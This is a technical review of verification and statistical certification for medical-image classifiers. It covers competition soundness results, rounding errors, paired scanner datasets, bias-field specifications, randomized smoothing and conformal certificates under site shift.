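The α,β-CROWN team designed SoundnessBench with counterexamples hidden where the usual searches are unlikely to find them. In 2026, α,β-CROWN found 45 of them, Vibecheck 39, NeuralSAT 13 and PyRAT 7. NeuralSAT also received eight penalties, and α,β-CROWN received one, its only penalty of the competition.

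SobolBox shows why even a thorough search cannot replace a proof. It samples many inputs, improves the most promising ones and can report "proved" if it finds no violation. Its developer describes that answer as unsound. On the sentence classifiers in 2025, SobolBox was credited with 795 proofs. α,β-CROWN proved only 433 of the 1,080 specifications and was credited with counterexamples to all the others, so at least 362 of SobolBox's accepted proofs conflicted with accepted counterexamples. The organisers' strictest check had penalised SobolBox only 21 times on that benchmark, partly because of rounding.

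### Rounding

Computers store numbers with limited precision. In the common 32-bit format, neighbouring numbers near 16 are about 0.0000019 apart. Suppose that, in exact arithmetic, the correct category scores 16.0000008 and a wrong one 16.0000002. The margin is positive, so the specification is true for that image, but the computer rounds both scores to 16 and the answer depends on how the software breaks ties. Rounding inside the network can also shift the two scores by different amounts and put the wrong category ahead.

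Szász and colleagues built networks to exploit such differences, but in the competition the differences arose unintentionally. Kaulen and colleagues found that the same counterexample could give different outputs on different hardware, so an input that violated the specification on the computer where it was found might not do so on the organisers' computer. They therefore scored the 2025 results twice, once with no tolerance and once accepting violations that held to within one millionth.

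This small tolerance raised the number of penalised answers in the main track from 62 to 495, most of them SobolBox's. On the CIFAR-100 networks, it moved NNV from first place to last, with 19 of its 190 proofs now counted as wrong. NNV's entry included a method with only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain some of these errors. On SoundnessBench, the tolerance changed the scoring of all 12 of NeuralSAT's proofs and all 18 of CORA's from right to wrong.

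Tolerance on inputs can also lead the organisers to penalise a correct proof. A classifier may be correct for every brightness change up to 0.05 but fail at 0.0500001, and that failure does not disprove a claim about changes up to 0.05. The 2026 rule therefore requires the counterexample's input to lie exactly within the perturbation set. The organisers then run the network on it with fixed software. If the output clearly violates the specification, the counterexample counts against any tool that reported a proof. If the output violates it only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still gets full points, and tools that reported a proof keep theirs, even though the answers contradict each other.

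A hospital needs a stricter standard, because it has to know what its own computer will do. If rounding can change each score by at most r, a proof that the margin is always greater than 2r in exact arithmetic also guarantees that the computed scores give the same classification. Finding such an r is difficult because it must cover every processor and every order of operations the software might use. PyRAT's developers say it accounts for floating-point rounding when it runs on a CPU, but they don't say this about its GPU mode.

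### Proofs that another program can check

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network once. When a tool returns "proved", users have no comparable check and must trust thousands of lines of code, and often a commercial optimiser as well. Ladner and colleagues describe a long-term goal of having tools also supply a proof that a separate program can check.

The earlier two-pixel example shows what such a proof could contain. The property was that σ(z) + σ(−z) exceeds 0.95 for every z from −2 to 2, and one split at zero was enough to prove it. The verifier would record the split and, for each half, the straight line it used as a lower bound on each pixel. The checker would confirm that the two halves cover the whole range and that, in each half, each line stays below its curve and the lines always add up to more than 0.95. The check would not depend on how the verifier chose the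 split or the lines, so a bug in that code could slow the tool but could not produce a false proof that passed the check.

The checker can be much simpler than the verifier, and it can use exact fractions to avoid rounding errors. But a proof with millions of cases may be slow to write and check. A proof also applies only to an ideal network without rounding errors, unless it includes bounds on the deployed network's rounding. A hospital or regulator could use such a checker without trusting the manufacturer's verifier, but would still have to decide whether the perturbation set matches the scanners in use.

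## Comparisons of simulated acquisition changes with real scans

Real scans are needed to test whether a simulated change of scanner resembles the real one. A simulation can match them by producing similar pixels, similar features inside the network, the same errors by the classifier, or the same ranking of several classifiers.

### What counts as a match

A classifier can give different answers for a generated image and the real one even when their pixels are similar. In the four-pixel example, this could happen when the images were within 0.01 of each other at every pixel. Large pixel differences can also leave the answer unchanged, as a shared brightness offset did for that classifier.

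Features are the lists of numbers that each layer of a network computes from the image. If a simulated scan and a real one have the same features at some layer, the classifier gives them the same answer, because the later layers receive only those features. A near match is weaker evidence, since the remaining difference may lie in the direction that the last layer weights most heavily. Scans whose features match in one network may also not match in another.

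A simulation can correctly predict how many errors a classifier will make on a new scanner without predicting which patients they will affect. For example, a classifier might miss tumours in ten patients on the new scanner and in a different ten on the simulated images. The predicted accuracy would be exactly right, but the prediction would be wrong for 20 patients.

A simulation can rank classifiers correctly without predicting the size of their losses correctly, and vice versa. If three classifiers lose 2, 4 and 6 percentage points on the real scanner, a simulation that predicts losses of 1, 2 and 3 points ranks them correctly but halves every loss. A simulation that predicts losses of 5, 4 and 3 points gets the average loss right but reverses the ranking.

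A hospital choosing between classifiers may need only their ranking, while one deciding whether to use a particular classifier needs the size of the loss. A proof requires the simulated pixels to match the real ones closely enough to meet the earlier conditions on α and β.

### Slides scanned on several devices

The best paired scans are of tissue slides. For *SCORPION*, Ryu, Song and colleagues (2025) scanned 48 slides on five devices from four manufacturers. They aligned the images and cut ten regions from each slide, which gave 480 regions with one image from each device.

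When the average and spread of each colour channel were plotted for all the images together, the scanners overlapped heavily, because tissue varies more than scanners do. Once the Leica AT2's values for the same region were subtracted, three of the other four scanners separated clearly from the AT2 in colour. The fourth, the Leica GT450, did not, but it did separate in the features of a network trained on ordinary photographs. A simulation that reproduced only the average and spread of each colour would therefore show almost no change between the AT2 and the GT450, although a network can detect the difference.

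Ryu and colleagues also measured how much a network's output changes with the scanner. Their network labels each pixel as cancer, supporting tissue or background, and they compared its outputs for two scans of the same region using the Dice score, which runs from 0 to 100, with 100 for identical outputs. The score averaged 84.9 over the ten pairs of scanners and was 75.6 for the worst pair. Training with random colour changes raised these to 86.8 and 78.7. The best method, which swapped coarse colour patterns between training images and penalised any change in the output, reached 90.3 and 85.4. Simulated colour changes thus cover part of the real difference between scanners.

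Some of the remaining disagreement may be unrelated to the type of scanner. SCORPION has only one scan per device, so it cannot be used to measure how much two scans on the same device would differ after imperfect alignment and refocusing. Agreement also does not prove that the outputs are correct. When Ryu and colleagues increased the penalty for inconsistent outputs too far, agreement between scanners kept rising while accuracy fell, because a network can be perfectly consistent by giving a trivial answer.

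*Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) uses 323 lung cancer specimens scanned on six devices. It measures accuracy by the AUC for detecting a mutation, and consistency by how much each specimen's prediction varies across scanners. If a new scanner raised every score by the same amount, the AUC would not change, but some patients' scores would cross the cut-off, which would change their predicted mutation status.

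The choice of scan pairs can make a scanner change look milder than it is. *Mind the Gap* (2022) describes an earlier collection of 44 samples scanned on five devices. The researchers had excluded six other specimens because at least one scan had severe artefacts. A generator trained on the remaining pairs would not learn those artefacts, so a perturbation set built from it would omit them.

*Registered multi-device/staining histology image dataset for domain-agnostic machine learning models* (Ochi, Komura and colleagues, 2024) describes PLISM, a collection of images that vary in both device and stain. The researchers stained 13 slides in different ways and captured each with seven slide scanners and six smartphones attached to a microscope. Each slide holds samples of 46 tissue types.

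The scanner pairs are more closely matched than the stain pairs. Two scans of one slide show the same cells, but a slice of tissue can be stained only once, so images with different stains come from neighbouring slices. After alignment, matching points in those slices were typically 43 micrometres apart, which is several cell widths. The pixel differences between two stains therefore partly reflect differences in tissue, and a generator trained on them could learn to add or remove cells.

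Across all 13 devices, the device accounted for nearly three times as much of the variation in hue as the stain, but the stain accounted for more than twice as much of the variation in saturation and brightness as the device. These figures include the phones, whose hues differ from the scanners' more than the scanners' hues differ from one another. *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation in computational pathology* (Schoenpflug, van den Berg et al., 2026) analysed the slide scanners alone, with the 11 more realistic stains. The colour contrast between the two dyes varied more with the stain, but the apparent strength of each dye varied slightly more with the scanner. A perturbation set for slide scanners should therefore include changes in the strength of each dye as well as in overall brightness.

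### An offset in feature space

Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, used PLISM to examine how scanners change a network's features. They used H-Optimus-0, a large pretrained encoder, to compute the features of 225 small images of colorectal cancer on each of seven scanners, then projected the features onto two dimensions. From one scanner to another, the cloud of points kept a similar shape and mostly shifted position. The scanner seemed to add nearly the same list of numbers to the features of every image, a near-linear offset that subtraction might undo.

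A two-dimensional projection can hide differences in the other dimensions. A second experiment also suggested that subtraction would not be enough. Filiot and colleagues took a small image from one SCORPION scanner and used its features to search for the same tissue in images from the other scanners, among many near-identical neighbours. A score of 1 means the correct matches always rank first. The original encoder scored 0.91, and a version fine-tuned to ignore scanner and stain scored 0.99. The original matched well only in its last few layers, while the fine-tuned version reached the same quality about eight layers earlier.

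They conclude that a correction applied only to the final features can reduce the shift but not remove it. The evidence is indirect, because the experiment compares two encoders without applying such a correction.

*One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models* (Hou and Huang, 2026) tests a correction trained on paired SCORPION scans. It predicts how a scanner has shifted one region's features, using other regions of the same slide as a reference. The correction reduced the average distance between the two scanners' features by 16.3–38.5%, so more than 60% of the distance remained even in the best case. In all four settings, reference regions from the same slide worked better than regions from unrelated slides on the same scanner, so part of the shift depends on the slide and is not a constant offset for each scanner. Some of the remaining distance may come from misalignment and noise,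 which no correction of this kind could remove.

An offset would make verification much easier. Suppose a simple linear classifier works on the features h, with margin w·h + b. If another scanner changes the features to h + d + e, where d is an offset from a known set D and the remainder e has length at most ρ, the answer stays correct whenever

w·h + b + (lowest value of w·d over D) − ρ‖w‖ > 0.

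Checking this takes one line of arithmetic for each offset and needs no generator or bounds on the encoder. The difficulty is that ρ is large. Hou and Huang's results suggest that the remainder is, on average, 61.5–83.7% as long as the original shift, so the classifier would need almost as large a margin as if the offset were unknown. A guarantee would need a worst-case limit, which is larger than the average.

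A scanner signature in an encoder's features is also a poor guide to errors. In the blood-cell study, Sharma and Tapadiva trained a simple classifier to identify the scanner from each encoder's features, and it did at least as well as a similar classifier did at identifying the cell type. But how well it identified the scanner was almost unrelated to how much accuracy the encoder lost on other datasets (rank correlation −0.09). Showing that a simulation reproduces a scanner's signature would therefore not establish that it reproduces the scanner's effect on diagnosis.

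### Paired scans in MRI and CT

Slides are easy to rescan because the tissue doesn't move or change. The MRI equivalent is a travelling-subject study, in which the same volunteers visit several scanners. The head lies at a different angle each time, so software must align the scans before their pixels can be compared. The volunteers are usually healthy, so their scans can show how a scanner affects the appearance of normal anatomy but not of a tumour.

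Repeat CT scans of people are hard to justify because of the radiation, but researchers can scan a test object, called a phantom, as often as they like. With a phantom made of known materials, they can measure a scanner's noise, sharpness and brightness errors, and they could use these measurements to set the limits of an acquisition formula. A phantom has no disease, so scanning one cannot show whether a classifier's answers change.

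For radiology, the best available tests of a simulation compare different patients on different scanners.

### Predicted and observed losses

In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) try to predict how much performance a classifier will lose on another scanner. They start from a causal diagram in which the type of scanner affects the image. For chest X-rays, the patient's recorded sex also affects the image, and the diagram assumes that scanner and sex don't affect each other.

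They then train a generator, a variational autoencoder with several layers of latent codes, on images labelled by scanner. To simulate a new scanner, the generator infers the codes that describe a patient's image, replaces the scanner label, and produces a new image from the same codes. Keeping the codes should preserve the anatomy while the scanner's style changes. The result is a "counterfactual", an estimate of what this patient's image would have looked like on the new scanner.

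The tests used two public collections, one of chest X-rays and one of mammograms. The researchers trained classifiers to detect pneumonia on X-rays from one of two manufacturers, Philips and IDC, and tested them on X-rays from the other. They trained other classifiers to grade breast density on mammograms from one scanner model and tested them on three other models. They used three network designs with three random seeds each, and matched the real test groups to the original ones by pneumonia and age for X-rays and by density for mammograms.

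For comparison, they also applied five simple changes to the original images: gamma, contrast, brightness, sharpness and blur, each at one fixed strength. The table gives the average error in the predicted change in performance, where performance is average precision for X-rays and AUC for mammograms.

| New scanner | Error with generated images | Error with the best simple change |
|---|---|---|
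| Philips X-ray | 0.017 | 0.041 |
| IDC X-ray | 0.032 | 0.031 |
| Senograph 2000D mammogram | 0.031 | 0.033 |
| Lorad Selenia mammogram | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| Clearview CSm mammogram | 0.003 | 0.013 |

The generated images were much better than the best simple change for two scanners and about the same for the others. Choosing the best simple change for each scanner favours the simple changes, because it differed between scanners and nobody would have known in advance which to use. On mammograms, tests with the simple changes showed almost no loss where the real losses were substantial. The classifiers had trained on images with random colour changes and blur, so they already tolerated much of what the simple tests applied. The generated images predicted the right direction in 96% of mammogram cases but underestimated the size of the loss, especially for the Senograph 2000D.

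On X-rays, the correlation between predicted and real changes was 0.93, compared with 0.30 for the best simple change. Agreement in ranking was much weaker, with a Kendall's τ (the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order) of 0.49.

The two figures differ because the classifiers fall into two groups. Performance dropped on Philips images and improved on IDC images, and the generator predicted both directions correctly. With nine classifiers in each group, 81 of the 153 possible pairs contain one from each group. If all 81 were in the right order and the order within each group was random, τ would be 81/153, or 0.53. The observed value is slightly lower. The simulation therefore predicted which change of scanner would reduce performance, but probably not which of the nine classifiers that change would affect least. For mammograms, the correlation was 0.69 and τ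 was 0.53.

Two features of the design limit what the results can support. The generator was trained on images from the new scanners, though without diagnoses and without the test patients, so it could not have predicted the effect of a scanner with no images in the training set. The real losses also come from different patients, and matching on age and diagnosis leaves other differences, such as how advanced the pneumonia was. Stammel and colleagues had no second scan of the same patient to compare with a generated image.

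The study therefore tests the size of the loss and the ranking, but not the pixels. A verifier also could not use the generated images directly, because a specification needs a set of images and each patient has only one image per scanner. The verifier would need a range of codes around each image, with limits taken from paired scans.

### Simulations without a second scanner

Schoenpflug and colleagues base the size of their simulated changes on dye strengths and colours measured on PLISM slides. Their method first estimates how much haematoxylin and eosin, the two standard dyes, each pixel contains. It uses the Beer–Lambert law, under which the light passing through a dye falls exponentially with the amount of dye. The method then recreates the image with the measured strengths or colours.

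One study tested 306 classifiers that detect a genetic feature of colorectal cancer, using slides from 738 patients. It ran each classifier on the original images and on four versions with simulated stains. The gap between a classifier's best and worst AUC ranged from 0.007 to 0.079. Classifiers with a higher AUC on the original images tended to have a smaller gap, but the correlation was weak (−0.28).

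Even limits taken from measurements can be too narrow. The angle between the two dyes' colours, which measures how distinct they are, ranged from 5.0° to 15.9° in the chosen PLISM conditions but from 5.1° to 23.6° in the patients' slides. The study also has no rescanned or restained slides from these patients, so it doesn't test whether the simulated stains cause the same errors as real ones.

A change in dye strength would be a convenient specification for a verifier because it has two parameters, one per dye, and each pixel value follows a smooth exponential curve that straight lines can bound.

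Other studies choose familiar image changes and treat them as scanner variation. In *Robustness Evaluation of a Foundation Segmentation Model Under Simulated Domain Shifts*, Basu (2026) altered 1,051 CT slices with blur, noise, lower resolution, and changes in contrast and gamma, described as simulated variation between scanners. The model's average Dice score for outlining the spleen was 0.9145 on the original slices. All ten changes moved the average by less than 0.01, and the stronger blur raised it by 0.0076. Basu concludes that the model is stable under moderate differences between scanners.

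Because no image came from a second scanner, the result may mean either that the model tolerates scanner differences or that the simulated changes don't resemble them. The mammogram results show that the second explanation is a serious possibility. The larger noise setting corresponds to about 39 Hounsfield units, the standard scale of CT brightness, which is not especially weak. But Basu added the noise to the finished image, independently at each pixel, whereas a scanner's noise passes through reconstruction and takes on a texture that depends on the reconstruction kernel. The model also received a box drawn around the correct outline of the spleen, which removed much of the opportunity for error.

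Descriptions of MRI robustness tests can obscure the same gap. *Frozen Brain MRI Foundation Model Representations Generalize Across Clinical Tasks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes its encoder's features as "stable under acquisition-related perturbations", but the robustness test uses common MRI artefacts. Stability under added artefacts is little evidence that the features are stable under changes in tissue contrast.

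### The size of verified bias fields

The bias field is the only acquisition change for which the size of the verified set can be compared with a published figure. Hoffmann estimates that brightness commonly varies by 10–20% across an MRI image. Verifiers represent the field with the polynomial M(u, v) and its limit ε, so comparing the two requires converting one measure to the other.

M can differ by at most ε between any two points in an image, and the largest difference is between the corner where u and v are zero and the opposite corner. If every row has the same field, only the terms u, u² and u³ can contribute, so M can differ by at most ε/5 from left to right. For the straight slope considered earlier, the limit is ε/15.

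| ε | Opposite corners | Left to right | Left to right, straight slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% (competition benchmark) | 6% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 20% | 4% | 1.3% |
| 40% (largest tested) | 40% | 8% | 2.7% |

The competition's set is therefore too small to contain any ordinary bias field. If Henriksen and Lomuscio's ε is a percentage, their largest set contains no left-to-right field that reaches 10%, whatever its shape. The limit is tighter for a field that is equally bright at both edges and brighter in the middle. At ε = 40%, the middle of each row can be only about 1% brighter than the edges.

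Raising ε would not solve the problem, because including a straight 10% slope requires an ε of 150%, and the set would then also include fields that multiply parts of the image by negative numbers.

One of Hoffmann's methods for simulating smooth patterns, linear interpolation between values on a coarse grid, could give a better set. With a 4 × 4 grid and a multiplier between 0.8 and 1 at each grid point, the verifier would have 16 inputs, as with the polynomial, and the formula would still fit into one linear layer. The set would contain every straight slope of up to 20% in any direction, and no field in it could vary by more than that. It would allow the full 20% drop between neighbouring grid points, which may be too abrupt, but linear limits on the difference between neighbours could exclude this.

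Hoffmann's suggested range for training goes up to a 50% drop, deliberately beyond what scanners produce. Such variety can help in training, but a specification that wide would allow unrealistic counterexamples.

The pixel changes in many verification experiments are small by comparison. A 10% bias field changes a mid-grey pixel by about 13 steps out of 255. The tests on medical images described earlier allowed each pixel to change independently by 1 to 5 steps, and the hardest competition benchmarks for vision transformers allowed a change of one step.

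### Handling an unrealistic counterexample

When a verifier returns a counterexample, developers can run the real generator and classifier on it to check that it isn't spurious. They then need to check whether a scanner could have produced the image. To do this, they can fit the formula or generator to real pairs of scans, as described earlier, and compare the fitted coefficients or latent codes with those of the counterexample. This comparison is useful only if the fitted images are close to the real scans.

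Checking each control separately can miss combinations that are absent from real pairs of scans. Suppose that in every real pair of CT scans the sharper image was also the noisier one, because a sharp kernel amplifies noise. A set with separate limits for sharpness and noise would also contain images that are very sharp and almost free of noise. Such an image could be a counterexample even though no real pair comes near that combination. Adding a limit that links sharpness to noise would exclude the combination for every patient.

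The right response depends on what the comparison shows:

- If real scans come close to the counterexample, the classifier is at fault and needs retraining.
- If the generator has distorted the anatomy or hidden a lesion, it needs more training pairs of the kind it handled badly. Every earlier proof must then be repeated, because the set has changed for all patients.
- If the generator works well but the limits allow combinations that no device produces, the developers should change the limits.
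- If there are too few pairs to decide, the counterexample should stay in the set until someone has scanned more.

Wu and colleagues propose a similar process, in which people review the simulated changes and the counterexamples. They argue that examining a counterexample can reveal whether the classifier or the generator failed, and that a generator's failure can point to conditions for which it needs more data. They compare this review to how industrial verification teams revise specifications with a product's engineers. They leave this cycle of "verify, debug, verify again" to future work and acknowledge that collecting data for a new kind of change can be costly.

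Human review will catch a missing organ or an impossible shadow, but it may miss subtler faults. Ryu and colleagues note that pathologists can disregard scanner differences that affect a network. The same skill could lead a reviewer to accept a generated image whose fine texture no scanner would produce. A reviewer might also reject a real image because its style is unfamiliar, particularly if it comes from a manufacturer that the hospital doesn't use. Showing reviewers a mixture of real second scans and generated ones, without saying which is which, would measure how well they can distinguish the two.

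The greater danger is that developers remove every failure by calling it unrealistic. In the earlier brightness example, cutting the set off at 41.3 produces a correct proof, but a scanner that operates at 41.5 will still cause an error. If developers do this often enough, the set will contain little more than the original image. The certified rate may then be close to 100%, even though the proof covers almost no changes in acquisition.

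Developers can guard against this by setting the rule for realism before they see any counterexamples, and by basing it on scans rather than on the classifier's answers. They also need paired scans that were not used to design the set. After each revision, they should report how many of these scans the set still covers, within the error that the specification allows. A revision that raises the certified rate but leaves out real scans the set used to cover has weakened the claim. Developers cannot reuse the same pairs for many rounds, because they would gradually fit the set to them. In a collection such as SCORPION, they should hold out whole slides, since ten regions from one slide share the same stain and much of the same tissue.

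## Statistical certificates and their validity at a new hospital

Unlike a deterministic proof, a statistical certificate holds with a stated probability. Its meaning depends on what varies at random, which can be the noise a program adds to an image, the changed images it samples, or the patients a hospital sees. Only a certificate based on patients can extend to future patients, and it can become invalid when the classifier moves to another hospital.

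### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee about a modified version of the classifier. To classify an image, the program makes many copies with random noise, runs the network on each copy and takes the most common answer. Suppose the noise is normal with standard deviation σ, and the network is correct on a share p of all possible noisy copies. If the image changes, this share can fall. It falls fastest when a flat boundary separates the correct answers from the wrong ones. That boundary lies at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from the centre of the noise, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Moving the centre onto the boundary reduces the share to one half. The smoothed classifier is therefore correct for every change shorter than

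R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

The exact value of p is unknown, so the program counts correct answers in a sample and uses a lower confidence limit on p, without having to bound the network's layers.

In the brightness example, the network fails only between t = 41.4 and t = 41.6. With σ = 1 and the noise centred on t = 40, 2.6% of the noisy copies fall in that interval, so p = 0.974 and R is about 1.94. The certified range includes t = 41.5, where the original network is wrong. The smoothed classifier is correct there because the network correctly classifies 92% of the noisy copies centred on that point. A hospital would have to deploy the smoothed classifier to benefit from the certificate.

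Wong and Kolter add the noise to the latent code of a learned perturbation set. They use 10,000 noisy copies per photograph and accept a 0.1% chance that a certificate is wrong. Even if all 10,000 answers agree, R is only about 3.2σ, so certifying a larger set requires more noise. These are their results for the CIFAR-10 corruptions:

| Noise σ | Accuracy, unchanged | Accuracy, corrupted | Certified at radius 2.7 | Certified at radius 3.9 |
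|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 93.8% | 92.5% | 34.7% | 0% |
| 1.22 | 94.0% | 92.6% | 66.1% | 15.3% |
| 3.19 | 86.7% | 84.7% | 86.7% | 39.4% |

The certified rate of 86.7% equals the accuracy on unchanged photographs, so it may be a copying error. A radius of 3.9 covers half of the codes. Wong and Kolter suspect that the method failed at the radius of 10.2 because the noise reaches too far, and they put the noise's typical length at 23. For a code of about 500 numbers, noise has that length at σ = 1. At σ = 3.19 its length would be about 71, far outside the full set's radius of 28. The generator would then receive codes unlike those of real changes.

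Smoothing a learned set is also difficult for scans because the certificate concerns noise added to the code that turns the first scan into the second, but a patient at the new hospital has only the second scan. This doesn't matter for a brightness offset, because adding noise to the second scan's brightness has the same effect. But a learned generator would use the second scan as a new original and produce different noisy copies, which the first scan's certificate does not cover.

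Running a network 10,000 times per image is also slow. *RRISE* (2026) trains a second network to estimate p in a single run and corrects the estimate with a calibrated offset. Its main comparison allows a total failure rate of 25%, far above Wong and Kolter's 0.1%.

### The conformal rule

Conformal methods turn results on past cases into a guarantee about the next one. They give each case a score, with higher scores for worse results. Take n calibration cases and one new case. If all n + 1 cases are exchangeable and no two scores are equal, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1. It is no larger than the k-th smallest calibration score exactly when its rank is k or lower, which has probability k/(n + 1). To make this probability at least 1 − α, choose

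k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. Ties can only increase the probability. Since k cannot exceed n, the rule needs at least 1/α − 1 cases, which is 19 for a 95% guarantee and 99 for a 99% guarantee. It makes no assumption about the network or the distribution of the scores.

The rule can be applied to paired scans to set β, the extra error that a specification should allow around a learned set. The score is the generator's error, the distance from the second scan to the closest image in S(x). With 99 held-out pairs and α = 0.05, k is 95, so β is the 95th smallest error. The second scan of a new pair then lies within β of S(x) with probability at least 95%, provided the new pair is exchangeable with the other 99. The developers must fix the generator and the radius δ before they look at these pairs.

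A verifier can then try to prove the specification with this β. The probability that a new patient has a proof and the classifier still gets the second scan wrong is at most 5%. The error rate among patients with a proof could be higher. If the verifier succeeds for 60% of patients, all the uncovered scans might belong to them, and the classifier could get the second scan wrong for up to 5/60, or 8.3%, of them.

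The 95% is also an average over possible calibration sets. For a given set of 99 pairs, the 95th smallest error has a 44% chance of covering less than 95% of future pairs. Using the 98th smallest reduces this chance to about 4%. A hospital that uses the largest error needs only 59 pairs for 95% coverage with 95% confidence, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05.

Each pair must come from a separate patient or slide, so SCORPION's 480 tissue regions count as only 48 cases. The guarantee no longer holds if the hospital buys a different scanner or a software update changes the images.

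This use of paired scans follows from the rule, but the closest published applications are in robotics. *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) samples differences between a simulator and a real robot and takes the largest, using the same confidence formula as for the 59 pairs. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) ranks how much a robot's actions change when its camera moves. It calibrates on 200 starting situations, and the resulting limits held in 99–100% of 100 other situations. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) measures the distance from real images to the closest generated image, as a paired-scan study would. But the real images it uses are the generator's training images, so the conformal rule gives no guarantee for new images.

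### Sampling in NNV3

NNV3's probabilistic mode applies the ranking rule to changed versions of a single image. It runs the network on random samples from the perturbation set and builds a region that should contain almost all the outputs. If no output in that region violates the specification, the tool reports that the property holds, with a stated coverage and confidence. Tumlin and colleagues tested this mode on three specifications for an object detector. Each check took about two minutes and used 9,230 calibration samples, for 99.9% coverage with 99.9% confidence.

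The figures for lung X-rays come from *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025), which uses a closely related method. The segmentation network has 14.8 million parameters and takes 512 × 512 pixel images. The method first runs the network on about 4,000 changed versions of an X-ray, compresses the outputs and encloses them in a convex shape. It then runs the network on 8,000 more versions, measures the error from replacing each output with the nearest point in the shape, and enlarges the shape according to the second-largest error.

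With 99.7% confidence, the enlarged shape contains the network's output for at least 99.9% of changed images. This holds for all 262,144 pixels at once, and the analysis took 5.6 minutes on average. The changes either altered the whole image slightly or darkened randomly chosen bright pixels, and neither simulates a change of scanner.

The samples are exchangeable because the computer draws them all from the same distribution, but the coverage applies only to that distribution. Suppose the computer draws t uniformly between 0 and 99 in the brightness example. The failure between 41.4 and 41.6 occupies 0.2% of the range, so about 16 of 8,000 samples would land in it. If the failure were a hundred times narrower, the expected number would be 0.16, and the certificate could be correct even though the failure remains. If another hospital's scanner always operated within that narrower range, the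 failure could affect every patient scanned there.

Sampling is still useful before a proof, and Akinwande and colleagues found most of the failures in their braking system that way.

### Certificates moved to another site

Conformal risk control extends the ranking rule from a yes-or-no outcome to an average loss. For a network that marks blood vessels on retinal photographs, the loss can be the share of true vessel pixels that it misses. Lowering the threshold for marking a pixel reduces this loss but produces more false marks. The method picks the highest threshold that satisfies

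(n·L + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α,

where L is the average loss on n calibration images. The added 1 allows for the worst possible loss on the new image. If the images are exchangeable, the expected loss on the new one is at most α.

*Silent Failure of Conformal Risk Certificates Under Imaging-Site Shift* (2026) tested such certificates across three public collections of retinal photographs, each with its own camera and population. When a certificate that limited missed vessel pixels to 15% was applied at a harder site, the network missed 27% of them. Nothing in the certificate for the unlabelled images showed that the limit had been exceeded.

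Site shift caused the failure in the retinal study. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026), which uses the same image collections, notes that they differ in resolution, equipment and annotation, and that one contains photographs of children. The collections have only 40, 20 and 28 images. We therefore cannot tell from the study how much of the failure came from the camera.

It tested two repairs that need no local labels. Recalibrating the network's probabilities had no effect. Methods such as temperature scaling preserve the order of the pixels' scores, so when the threshold is chosen again, it marks the same pixels. Reweighting gives more influence to calibration images that resemble those at the new site. This is valid in theory, but hardly any calibration image resembled the new ones, and a program could tell the sites apart almost perfectly (AUC 1.00). The weights therefore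 became effectively unlimited, and no useful threshold remained.

Six labelled images from each of the two shifted sites were enough to restore a valid certificate there. Six is also the smallest number for which the formula can give a limit of 15%. With six calibration images, the average loss can be at most 0.83%, so the threshold must be very conservative. The paper nevertheless describes the restored certificates as informative. Where no labels are available, it proposes detecting unfamiliar sites from the images alone and referring those cases to a person.

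If the loss is the share of ill patients missed, only ill patients count towards the six, and the classifier would have to detect all of them. In a screening programme where 1% of people are ill, a hospital would have to screen about 600 people to find six.

*Bound-Aware Per-Organ Recall Risk Control for Multi-Organ CT Segmentation* (Adhikary, Chabi and Mastmeyer, 2026) reports a similar failure in a network that outlines 12 abdominal organs. They set thresholds on 236 scans from one collection so that the network would miss at most 10% of each organ on average, then applied them to 163 scans from another. Seven organs exceeded the limit. The share missed rose from 6.3% to 29.7% for the duodenum and from 6.4% to 14.3% for the right kidney. The second collection lacks scanner and protocol details, so it is unclear whether the scanner caused these increases.

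With only 59 calibration scans, two organs typically exceeded the limit instead of seven. The smaller sample required lower, more cautious thresholds, which marked more tissue and produced more false positives. A certificate can therefore still hold at a new hospital because its threshold was too cautious to be useful. For both adrenal glands, the threshold was zero even with all 236 scans, so the network marked every voxel.

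Adhikary and colleagues restored useful certificates for six organs with 25 labelled local scans. These certificates limit the average loss with 90% confidence over the choice of calibration scans. Conformal risk control needed only 10–15 scans, but its guarantee is weaker. With 25 scans, it kept the average loss below 10%, but for one organ 17.4% of patients had a loss above 10%.

Average coverage can also hide lower coverage in some groups of patients. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* reports 90% coverage across all patients in a collection of hospital records, but 82% in one subgroup.

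### Calibrating on simulated images

If local labels are scarce, developers might calibrate on simulated images instead, but the failure rate on real images can then exceed the chosen limit. In *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (2026), a network estimates a spacecraft's position and orientation, and a conformal threshold turns this estimate into a set of possible answers. After calibration on synthetic images with a 10% failure limit, the set was non-empty but excluded the correct answer for 8.0% of the images in one real collection and 18.1% in another. With a 20% limit, this happened for more than 40% of the images in both collections.

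Calibrating on synthetic images translated to look like the real ones restored the stated coverage for every failure limit of 10% or more. *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification* (2026) found that regions calibrated on synthetic images would have to be 1.2 to 13 times as large to cover 90% of real cases. A scan generator might similarly improve a threshold for a new device, but checking this would require labelled real scans.

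A verifier can also be used to adapt a conformal method to a new scanner. For classification, the method usually returns a set of categories that contains the correct one with probability at least 1 − α. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024) preserves this guarantee under small pixel changes. It bounds the network's outputs for every image close to the one received, and includes every category that could qualify for any of those images. If the unchanged original is among them, the larger set contains every category in the original's set.

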